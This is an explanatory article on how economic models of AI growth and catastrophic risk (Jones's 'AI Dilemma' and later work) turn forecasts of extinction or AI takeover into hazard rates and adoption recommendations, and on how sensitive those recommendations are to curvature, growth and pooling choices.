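# Calibrating Economic Models of AI Growth and Catastrophic Risk, and How Fragile Their Conclusions Are

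## How a growth-risk model turns its inputs into a recommendation

A growth-risk model is an economic model that weighs the possible gains from advanced AI, chiefly higher consumption and longer lives, against the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Economists in this field usually define catastrophe as human extinction or, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) put it in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The output is a recommendation, such as whether to adopt the technology, how many years to run it, or how much to spend on making it safe. Published models produce very different recommendations, and most of the difference comes from a few of their inputs.

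Trammell and Aschenbrenner find the suspicion that growth can be dangerous both in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 Club of Rome report, and in recent calls for a pause in AI development. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, gave the AI version a simple form in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023). He noted that machines able to produce ideas might remove the limit that the supply of human researchers puts on growth, but that leading AI researchers warn such machines might wipe humanity out. He added that an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the one most likely to be dangerous. A journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, and several later authors extend the model or argue with it.

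### The decision and its inputs

In the simplest version of the decision, society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. In another version, society chooses how long to run AI before switching it off. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop AI and asks what share of GDP should go to safety. The paper recommends giving up consumption until the last dollar given up is worth as much as the reduction in extinction risk it buys. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of waiting. A pause gives safety researchers time to make the AI less dangerous before anyone runs it, but it postpones the growth.

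All these versions use much the same inputs. They need a probability of catastrophe, and growth and death rates with and without AI. They also need values for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, what a year of life is worth, and how much the future counts relative to the present. Models of safety spending or of pausing need an estimate of how much risk a dollar or a month of safety work removes.

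### The planner

Jones and those who build on his work usually assume that a planner makes the decision. The planner is an imagined single decision-maker who maximises the welfare of everyone the model counts. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively about AI "a big if!". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that a few people with exceptionally low aversion to risk will decide instead. The planner's answer still serves as a standard because it is what a society would choose if it could choose collectively, given the values the economist has written into the model.

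Jones's planner treats one person in ten dying for certain as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies, because each individual faces the same odds either way. Jones concedes that many people feel the two are different, and that this intuition could lead to more cautious advice.

The planner also discounts the future at a rate ρ per year, so a year of good life counts for less the later it comes. At 2 percent, a year of life 35 years from now counts about half as much as one today.

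### Utility and the value of a year of life

To compare consumption with survival, the planner needs a utility function, which assigns a number u(c) to living for a year at consumption c. Jones uses the form that macroeconomists call CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

The curvature γ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 2 the utility function is ū − 1/c. If today's consumption is 1, doubling it adds a half to utility, doubling it again adds a quarter, and all further doublings together add another quarter, so utility never rises above ū. Utility has a ceiling like this whenever γ is above 1. Without one, at γ = 1 or below, enough consumption can make up for nearly anything.

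The constant ū is also needed because Jones assigns death a utility of zero. When γ is above 1, the consumption term is always negative, so without a positive constant every life, however rich, would rank below death and the planner would prefer extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead keeps utility from going negative by assuming that consumption never falls below one unit.

How large ū should be depends on how much people value being alive. Jones measures this with

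v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c),

where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The numerator is what a year of life is worth in utility, and the denominator turns that into years of the person's own consumption. At γ = 2 the formula reduces to v(c) = ūc − 1. Jones sets v at 6 for the average American today, a figure he takes from the sums people pay for safety, so ū must be 7. It follows that an average American already enjoys six-sevenths of the utility that unlimited consumption could provide. It also follows that v rises with income: at twice today's consumption a year of life is worth 13 years of today's consumption per person doubled, in other words 13 years of what that richer person consumes. People who have more to live on have less to gain from still more, and more to lose by dying.

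### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard over all the years at risk. The chance of survival is e^(−H), so the catastrophe probability is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 percent a year for 40 years gives H = 0.4 and a catastrophe probability of 33 percent. The probability is less than 40 percent because each year's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

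State risk is danger that accumulates the longer we stay at a given level of technology. For example, the total risk from asteroids keeps growing until we can deflect them. Transition risk, also called step risk on the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* page, is danger that comes with each advance to a new level of technology, however long the advance takes.

### The run-time rule

In Jones's first model the planner chooses T, the number of years for which to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption at rate g and carries a hazard δ. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀·e^(gT), and the world has survived with probability e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting everything happen at once. The planner picks T, humanity takes the whole gamble on the spot, and if it survives, N people consume c for ever. A constant stream of utility u(c), discounted at ρ, is worth u(c)/ρ,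 so expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀·e^(gT)).

Now let the planner consider a little more AI use. Per extra year, the hazard destroys the entire future with probability δ, an expected loss of δ × (N/ρ) × u(c). The same year of growth raises consumption by g·c, and each unit of that is worth u′(c), so the gain is (N/ρ) × u′(c) × g·c. The planner goes on while the gain is larger than the loss and stops when the two are equal:

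δ·u(c) = g·c·u′(c), which rearranges to v(c) = g/δ.

Under the run-time rule, the planner keeps AI on until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate AI yields divided by the hazard rate it creates. Population size N and the planner's discount rate ρ cancel from both sides of the equation, so neither affects the answer in this model.

With γ = 2, growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, and v(c) = 7c − 1 reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or 1.57 times today's level. At 10 percent growth that takes 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. If the hazard is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth 6 at today's consumption, so the planner never switches the AI on. On the same curve, someone with half the average American's consumption has a v of only 2.5 and would want to go ahead even at the higher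 hazard. Jones likewise expects poorer people to be more willing than rich ones to take the gamble.

The stopping point depends only on the ratio g/δ, so if both numbers double, the planner stops at the same consumption in half the time, having run the same total risk. For a given ratio, total risk depends on how much consumption grows, not how quickly. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in conference slides for their paper, treat Jones's model as a case of transition risk in which the speed of growth does not directly change the cumulative hazard.

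Jones also assumes that growth stops when AI use stops, which makes using AI look better. *Extension for EAs* instead assumes that the economy grows at 2 percent a year outside the period of AI use. This shortens the optimal period of AI use, and for some inputs the planner chooses not to use AI at all.

### The break-even rule and a reference case

In the second model, the planner can no longer turn AI off after adopting it. The economy grows whether or not the planner adopts AI. Adoption carries a one-time probability that everybody dies, and if that doesn't happen, the danger is over. Jones uses δ for both this probability and the yearly hazard, although they are different quantities.

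Welfare is now a sum over all future years of the year's utility, times the number of people alive, times the discount factor. Population grows at the birth rate b less the death rate m, so the weight on each later year shrinks at the combined rate r = ρ − b + m. With today's consumption set at 1 and growth at rate g, the sum per person now alive is

U = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)],

and at γ = 2 this is just ū/r − 1/(r + g). The term ū/r is what people would have if they lived at the ceiling of utility from today onwards. The term after it is their shortfall from the ceiling, which shrinks when growth is faster.

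Without AI the planner gets U(without AI) for certain. With AI the planner gets U(with AI) if humanity survives and zero if it does not, so adoption is worthwhile as long as

(1 − δ) × U(with AI) > U(without AI).

The risk at which the two sides are equal is the break-even risk:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

If the one-time risk is below δ*, the planner adopts.

The reference case here is Jones's central example, in which curvature is 2 and v(c) is 6 today, so ū is 7. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and by 10 percent with it. Mortality is 1 percent a year with or without AI, and the discount rate net of births, ρ − b, is 1 percent, so r is 2 percent.

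The ceiling term is 7/0.02 = 350 with or without AI. Without AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so welfare is 325. With AI, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, so welfare is 341.7. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. The planner accepts AI if the one-time extinction risk is 4 percent and rejects it at 6 percent.

The two welfare figures are in years of a present-day person's consumption. If consumption stayed at today's level forever, welfare would be 6/0.02 = 300. Ordinary growth adds 25, and raising growth to 10 percent adds a further 16.7. The planner would therefore be risking 325 to gain about 17, and accepts only a small probability of catastrophe. Even unlimited consumption from the first day would raise the total only to 350, and δ* to 7.1 percent.

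The reference case omits, among other things, any health benefits from AI and any risk of catastrophe in a world without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025, December version) object that the literature has studied the trade-off "in static settings where stagnation is perfectly safe". The following sections change one input of the reference case at a time.

### What calibration means when there is nothing to match

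Economists normally calibrate a model by choosing its parameters so that it reproduces observed facts. For example, they might pick the discount rate that makes a model of saving match actual interest rates. They then use the model to answer a new question, and its match with known facts is the reason to take the answer seriously.

Some of the reference case rests on this kind of footing and some of it does not.

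| Input | Reference value | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without AI | 2% a year | US growth over the past 150 years |
| Value of a year of life today, v(c) | 6 | Valuations of life in the United States |
| Mortality | 1% a year | A round number; it implies a life expectancy of 100 years |
| Discount rate net of births, ρ − b | 1% a year | An assumption |
| Curvature, γ | 2 | Common practice in macroeconomics; Jones also reports 1.01 and 3 |
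| Growth with AI | 10% a year | A deliberately generous guess |
| One-time catastrophe probability | None; the reader compares it with δ* | Nothing observed |

The inputs in the lower rows matter most to the recommendation, and they are the ones without data. In Jones's first model, raising the yearly hazard from 1 to 2 percent changes the advice from several years of AI to none, and he writes that these numbers are "completely made up". Better fieldwork could not fix this. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, told Andy Fitch in an interview that a scientist might want a thousand trials and at least ten occurrences to pin down the probability of a one-in-a-hundred event. With extinction there can be no occurrences to count, so Ord uses what he calls evidential probabilities, which people reach by reasoning from the best evidence available. The effect of safety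 spending is similarly hard to measure, and Jones considers every value from 0 to 99 percent for the share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate.

The break-even rule avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require a catastrophe probability. Jones rightly presents this as an advantage, since the threshold δ* depends only on welfare and people who disagree about the danger can still agree on it. But anyone who wants a recommendation must compare the threshold, which is 4.9 percent, with their own probability of catastrophe. In the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 percent or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. At 5 percent the reference planner is nearly indifferent, and at 10 percent the planner rejects AI.

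## From forecasts of catastrophe to a hazard rate

The survey medians of 5 and 10 percent can be used directly in the break-even rule, which takes a one-time probability. The run-time rule takes a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year of use. Forecasters seldom state one, so a modeller usually has to derive it from a probability stated for some period.

### The conversion

Suppose the hazard stays at h a year for T years. The cumulative hazard is hT and the catastrophe probability is P = 1 − e^(−hT). Solving for h gives

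h = −ln(1 − P)/T.

For a forecast of 10 percent, the numerator of the hazard rate is −ln(0.9) = 0.105, and the denominator depends on the period the forecaster had in mind. In the reference case, the run-time planner uses AI only if the hazard rate is below g/v(c), which is 10 percent divided by 6, or 1.67 percent a year.

| Period for the 10 percent | Hazard per year | Years of AI use | Total risk the planner runs |
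|---|---|---|---|
| 75 years (roughly until 2100) | 0.14% | 23 | 3.2% |
| 10 years | 1.05% | 4 | 4.2% |
| 18 months | 7.0% | 0 | 0 |

Given a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the planner may use AI for two decades or not at all, depending on the period the forecast covers. If that period is shorter than 6.3 years, the planner never switches AI on. At a risk of 7 percent a year, AI would have to raise consumption by more than 42 percent a year before the planner switched it on.

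The break-even rule does not depend on T, and it rejects AI in every row because the 10 percent risk exceeds the 4.9 percent cutoff. The rules disagree about the 75-year forecast because the run-time planner can turn the AI off. It does so after 23 years, when the cumulative risk is only 3.2 percent, and keeps the higher consumption.

Reports of a forecast can change the period it covers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the correct period in the article, but its summary says "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post and then restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030. Ten percent over ten years is 1.05 percent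 a year, at which the reference planner uses AI for four years. If the same 10 percent applies to the period from September 2026 to the end of 2030, the rate is about 2.5 percent a year and the planner never starts using AI. Because Hubinger wrote "more than" 10 percent, his forecast also allows for risks above 15.4 percent over ten years, at which the planner never uses AI either.

### Which outcome the forecaster had in mind

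Jones's planner assigns the catastrophe a welfare of zero, which fits extinction, but most forecasts cover a wider range of outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the long-term future. People could still live in material comfort after losing that influence.

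AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asks in a single question for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who answers 10 percent may think that most of it is disempowerment, and the planner then has to decide how bad disempowerment would be. If half of the 10 percent is extinction and the other half is futures in which people live on with half the welfare they would otherwise have had, the expected loss equals that of a 7.5 percent chance of extinction.

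The Forecasting Research Institute defines catastrophe by death toll instead. Its expert panel estimates the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a single five-year period. In Jones's model, the harm is proportional to the number of people killed, so a 10 percent chance of an event that kills exactly one person in ten and does no lasting damage is as bad as a 1 percent chance of extinction. If the event kills everyone, the same forecast is a 10 percent chance of extinction. A 10 percent forecast on this definition could therefore be equivalent to an extinction risk anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, a range that includes the break-even risk of 4.9 percent.

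Forecasts that use a lower threshold for catastrophe can badly mislead a modeller. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 had more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years. Ten percent over five years converts to 2.1 percent a year, which is high enough for the reference planner to stop. But "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a million people is about one in eight thousand of the world's population.

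### By what date

The version of the AI Impacts question that most respondents see specifies no time period, and neither do many individual estimates. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with twelve current and former AI company staff, reports that Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda puts it at 10 percent or more, both without a stated period.

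A 10 percent probability of catastrophe with no date attached cannot come from a constant hazard, because a constant hazard that never ends makes catastrophe certain eventually. Anyone who gives that answer must think that the danger passes, or at least shrinks fast enough for the cumulative hazard to level off. The answer fits the break-even rule, where humanity takes the risk once. To use it in the run-time rule, the modeller has to invent a date.

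AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods explains that respondents are randomly given one of three versions of the question, one of which adds a hundred-year limit. In 2023 the median answer to each version was 5 or 10 percent. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that wording has little effect on the answers, and infers that the median researcher puts the risk over all time at 5 percent or more. The similarity is less reassuring for converting the answers to a hazard rate, because researchers either think nearly all the risk falls in the first hundred years or pay little attention to the date.

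The hazard rate also depends on when the danger starts, because the run-time rule counts years of AI use, whereas forecasters count calendar years. If the dangerous systems arrive halfway through Hubinger's decade, the 10 percent risk is spread over only five years of use, and the hazard doubles to 2.1 percent a year. Over longer periods the start matters less. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest AI Impacts survey, reports that respondents see an even chance by 2042 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. A 10 percent risk spread between 2042 and 2100 is 0.18 percent a year, compared with 0.14 percent if the danger starts now.

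### On what condition

A planner who is deciding whether to allow AI needs the probability of catastrophe if AI goes ahead. An unconditional forecast also includes the chance that powerful AI never arrives. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner split the catastrophe probability into four parts:

- p₁, the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within the period;
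- p₂, the probability that it then takes over the main decisions;
- p₃, the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing;
- p₄, the probability that goals which start out right go wrong later and nobody can correct them.

The total probability is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, which is 19 percent when all four values are one half. The planner needs the probability given that the AI arrives, which is 37.5 percent. The two economists also choose values that reproduce a well-known estimate of 0.38 percent from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions. They set p₁ at 0.2 and the rest at 0.1, which implies a conditional risk of 1.9 percent, five times the unconditional estimate. They stress that the four values are their own illustrations. As far as they know, nobody has yet asked experts to estimate the four probabilities separately.

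An unconditional forecast may also factor in future regulation. A reader of Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Using their low risk estimates as a reason to leave AI unrestricted would be circular.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports how much the condition matters to one group of experts. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its panel about a world of slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a world of rapid progress, in which by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probability of the catastrophe described above was:

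| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A model that combines growth of 10 percent a year with a 2 percent risk takes its benefits from the rapid scenario and its dangers from the slow one. The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent in the rapid scenario, so in their view some of the danger would remain without AI.

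Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on safety policy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds a model on judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent if companies go at full speed through an 18-month "takeoff period", which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the probability is about 40 percent. Gan interprets the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control.

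### What shape the risk has

The formula assumes that the hazard is the same every year. We can roughly test this with the panel's forecasts for three dates. If we treat the rapid-progress medians as one person's forecasts, the hazard is about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and 0.11 percent a year after that. A constant hazard fitted to the 10 percent probability by 2100 is 0.14 percent a year, which understates the hazard before 2050 by about a third.

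Over a takeoff the error is far larger. Seventy-five percent means a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a constant hazard would be 0.077 a month. In Gan's scenario, where danger rises with capability, the monthly hazard starts at 0.0047 and finishes at 1.20, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1.)

The next table converts some of the best-known forecasts to hazard rates with the constant-hazard formula, then applies both rules in the reference case. It treats every outcome as extinction. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is their forecast of extinction by 2100, from an earlier tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) puts the gap between the superforecasters and the subject experts in that tournament at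 roughly a factor of ten. Samotsvety is a forecasting team whose 2022 estimate Gan cites.

| Forecast | Probability | Hazard per year | Run-time rule | Break-even rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% | 57 years of AI | Adopt |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, rapid progress, over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | 0.14% | 23 years | Reject |
| Samotsvety, misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 0.37% | 14 years | Reject |
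| Hubinger, extinction within ten years | More than 10% | More than 1.05% | 4 years at most | Reject |
| AI Futures Project, 18-month full-speed takeoff | 75% | 92% | Never start | Reject |

The probabilities in the table differ by a factor of about 200, while the hazards differ by a factor of about 19,000. Much of the difference between forecasters that enters the run-time rule therefore comes from the different periods their forecasts cover. The choice of rule also matters, because the two rules give opposite advice in three of the five rows.

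### Pooling many answers into one

The model needs a single probability, but a survey collects many. For its December 2024 survey, published in September 2026, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Portfolio reports that 2,052 replied, a response rate of 10 percent, and that 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. On the question with no time limit, the mean answer was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. Hanania gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 percent.

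Five invented answers are enough to show what the choice of average does: 1, 2, 5, 20 and 70 percent.

The median is the middle answer, 5 percent. The mean is their sum divided by five, 19.6 percent. For the geometric mean of odds, turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root, and turn the result back into a probability. It comes to 8.4 percent. If all five forecasts cover the next ten years, the reference planner has this choice:

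| Method | Pooled probability | Hazard per year | Years of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 0.51% | 11 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.4% | 0.87% | 6 |
| Mean | 19.6% | 2.18% | 0 |

If one of the five people is right and nobody can tell which, the mean is the correct probability for an outsider to hold, but the person who said 70 percent accounts for most of it. The median avoids that problem but ignores how high the highest answers are, so it would be the same if the 70 had been 99. If all five people learn something that doubles their odds, the geometric mean of odds doubles too, so it makes no difference whether one pools the answers before or after the news. However, it is very sensitive to answers near zero. Changing the 1 percent to 0.001 percent lowers the pooled probability from 8.4 to 2.2 percent, while the mean hardly changes. A single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled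 probability zero, and researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have answered both 0 and 100 percent, so a modeller would first have to trim the data. Averaging the five hazards instead of the five probabilities gives another figure, 3.0 percent a year.

No method of pooling forecasts can correct for a badly chosen sample of forecasters. AI Impacts tries to limit the bias by writing to every author it can find at its chosen venues, paying respondents, and sending an invitation that does not mention risk. It reports that in 2023 the median forecast among researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines was 5 percent, the same as in the whole sample. This is fairly good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the median, but a small group can still raise the mean. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than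 they used to.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey frames the question, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their main worry when they could answer freely. That result is compatible with a 10 percent median, because a researcher can put 10 percent on extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In the December 2024 round, 83 percent of respondents rated AI-made false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

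In a November 2026 study, Kauk put the undated AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each available reasoning setting. He asked for a probability, a 90 percent interval and the most likely cause. The models' median was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of them fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023 had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of them fell between 0 and 70 percent.

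This agreement does not amount to 241 independent pieces of evidence. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18 percent of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers probably echo published polls and the choices developers made in training. A modeller who averaged them with the AI Impacts results would partly be counting the same survey twice. Copying does not obviously explain why more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Kauk says this pattern would fit the idea that better models know more about their own abilities, but does not prove it. Newer models also agree with each other more closely, but shared training data would explain that as well as better self-knowledge would.

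### What modellers have done with the numbers

Jones's run-time model uses made-up hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year rather than any of these forecasts. The result is most dramatic with log utility, where v(c) = 6 + log c in units of today's consumption. At 1 percent a year, the planner keeps the AI on until v(c) reaches 10, which requires log c to rise by 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. That takes 40 years at 10 percent growth, and the chance of extinction over that time is one in three. At 2 percent, the planner shuts the AI down at once, just as with γ = 2.

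With these inputs, the optimal number of years to run the AI is 1/δ − 60. The planner runs it for 20 years at a hazard of 1.25 percent a year, and for less than 7 at 1.5 percent. Strangely, the log-utility planner takes more total risk when the technology is safer, because it runs the AI for much longer. At 0.14 percent a year, the figure for a 10 percent risk over 75 years, this planner runs the AI for some 650 years and accepts a 60 percent chance of extinction.

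Jones made up his values before the December 2024 survey existed, but they are close to what it would have given him if respondents were thinking of the next ten years. The median answer of 10 percent converts to 1.05 percent a year, and the mean of 18.3 percent converts to 2.02 percent. With log utility, the median implies that the best choice is 35 years of AI with a one-in-three risk of human extinction, while the mean implies that the best choice is to use no AI.

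Others have tried to keep their results from depending on the forecasts. Growiec and Prettner list individual estimates from below 0.01 percent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI extinction) and decline to pick one. They ask instead how large a risk the planner would tolerate, and what the planner would pay to remove it. Gan starts from a forecast, the 75 percent, then reruns his scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent, and his main result doesn't change. That result is the minimum productivity of safety research at which a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly danger and a limit on delay. It stays the same because he sets the cap so that meeting it takes exactly one year of delay, so a lower probability of catastrophe lowers the danger and the cap in proportion. Results of this kind don't depend on which forecaster is right, but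 they aren't enough to decide whether to go ahead.

### Can anyone check these forecasts?

Shendruk argues that a figure such as Hubinger's sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that no data support. Converting the figure to an annual rate can make this worse, because 1.05 percent a year looks like a measurement.

Forecasters usually earn trust through their record on resolved questions, but a correct forecast of extinction can never be rewarded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the mean estimate for the extinction or near-extinction of humanity by 2100 was 5 percent in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner pass on a warning that this estimate is probably too low because "points won't matter if everybody dies," so forecasters can safely predict survival.

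Survival is also weak evidence against a small forecast of catastrophe. Suppose ten years pass without one. A forecaster who had put the decade's risk at 10 percent gave this outcome a probability of 0.9, and a sceptic who had put it at zero gave it a probability of 1, so the decade favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. Surviving a full-speed takeoff would be stronger evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast of 75 percent, favouring the sceptic by a factor of four. But that forecast can't be tested this way if the world proceeds cautiously enough to avoid a full-speed takeoff.

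AI Impacts concedes most of the criticism. It calls its numbers rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. It also discusses the worry that people unused to probabilities may say 5 percent when they mean something like 0.01 percent. It replies that decisions about AI already rest on guesses. A government that rushes a technology is betting that the risk is low, whether or not it writes a number down, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than an unstated guess. It adds that the survey disproved the earlier claim that nobody working in AI was worried.

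That defence works well for deciding whether the risk deserves attention, but less well for growth-risk models, whose conclusions depend on differences the surveys cannot resolve. Another reader of Hanania's essay remarks that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same policy, an effort to cut the chance by orders of magnitude. But the planner in the break-even rule can only adopt or refuse, and adopts at 2 percent and refuses at 17.

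Forecasts of nearer, smaller events offer a partial check. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the general public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, comes by 2031, so their judgment on this question could be tested within a few years. Skill at forecasting accidents of that size may not carry over to forecasting extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each link in a catastrophe needs its own evidence, from the first failure through its spread to the failure of intervention and recovery. An accident that kills 50 people provides evidence about the early links but very little about whether humanity could recover from a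 vastly larger one.

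## The size and timing of the growth boost

The break-even rule compares the catastrophe probability with a threshold, and the growth boost largely determines how high that threshold can be. A modeller has to choose whether AI raises the growth rate or lifts income only once, and how much of the extra GDP people consume. If the growth rate rises, the modeller must also choose the new rate, the year it begins and how long it lasts. The reference case uses favourable assumptions throughout. Growth jumps from 2 to 10 percent on the day of adoption and stays there forever, and everyone's consumption grows with it.

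### What faster growth is worth

With the other reference inputs fixed, the break-even risk at an AI growth rate of g is

δ* = 1 − 325/(350 − 1/(0.02 + g)).

The table gives the result for several growth rates, and again with γ = 1.01, which Jones uses to approximate log utility.

| Growth with AI | Break-even risk, γ = 2 | Break-even risk, γ = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 17% |
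| 10% | 4.9% | 35% |
| 30% | 6.3% | 63% |
| Infinite | 7.1% | 93% |

At γ = 2, increasing growth from 2 to 5 percent raises the threshold by 3.2 points, while increasing it from 30 percent to infinity adds only 0.8. Welfare falls short of its ceiling of 350 by 25 units under ordinary growth of 2 percent, 14.3 at 5 percent, 8.3 at 10 percent, and 3.1 at 30 percent. After 20 years of 10 percent growth, people already have 98 percent of the utility that unlimited consumption could give them, so even faster growth helps mainly in the early years.

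A one-time risk of 2 percent is worth taking if AI brings growth of at least 3.4 percent, and a risk of 5 percent requires growth of at least 10.7 percent. No growth rate justifies a risk above 7.1 percent. A planner who reads the latest AI Impacts median of 10 percent as a chance of extinction can therefore ignore the dispute about growth, at least if higher consumption is AI's only benefit.

In the run-time rule, growth matters a great deal near the threshold for switching the AI on and much less elsewhere. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, the planner switches the AI on only if it raises growth above 6 percent. The planner runs it for about two years at 7 percent growth, four and a half at 10 percent, and five at 30 percent, accepting total risks of 1.9, 4.4 and 4.8 percent respectively.

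The size of the growth boost matters much more when utility is close to logarithmic. With log utility (γ = 1), each extra percentage point of growth adds 25 units of welfare, however fast the economy is already growing. At γ = 2, going all the way from 2 percent growth to infinite consumption adds only 25 units. Jones shows that with γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for an immediate singularity, meaning infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers a higher γ.

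*The Economics of p(doom)* finds the same split with a different calibration. At a discount rate of 3 percent, its log-utility planner tolerates an 8.7 percent chance of immediate extinction for 5 percent growth and a 53 percent chance for 40 percent growth. With curvature of 1.5, the tolerated risk only rises from 0.11 to 0.30 percent. (The paper's text gives the tolerated risk at 30 percent growth as 0.0028 percent, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.)

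### Where the growth numbers come from

Jones picks 10 percent to give AI the benefit of the doubt. He notes that in a semi-endogenous growth model, where long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, reaching 10 percent would require the research workforce to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. That would be very hard, but some observers think AI could make it possible by doing the research itself.

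Growiec and Prettner go higher. In their model, a shortage of workers limits how much firms gain today from adding machines. Once AI can do all the thinking, firms can copy the software onto every new chip, and output can grow as fast as the stock of computers and robots. They estimate from the historical record of Moore's law that computing hardware grows 20 to 30 percent a year, and they assume that energy and other complements to computing don't run short. They leave out the recent growth of training compute and the gains in algorithmic efficiency, which have been faster. Their simulations cover growth from 5 to 40 percent.

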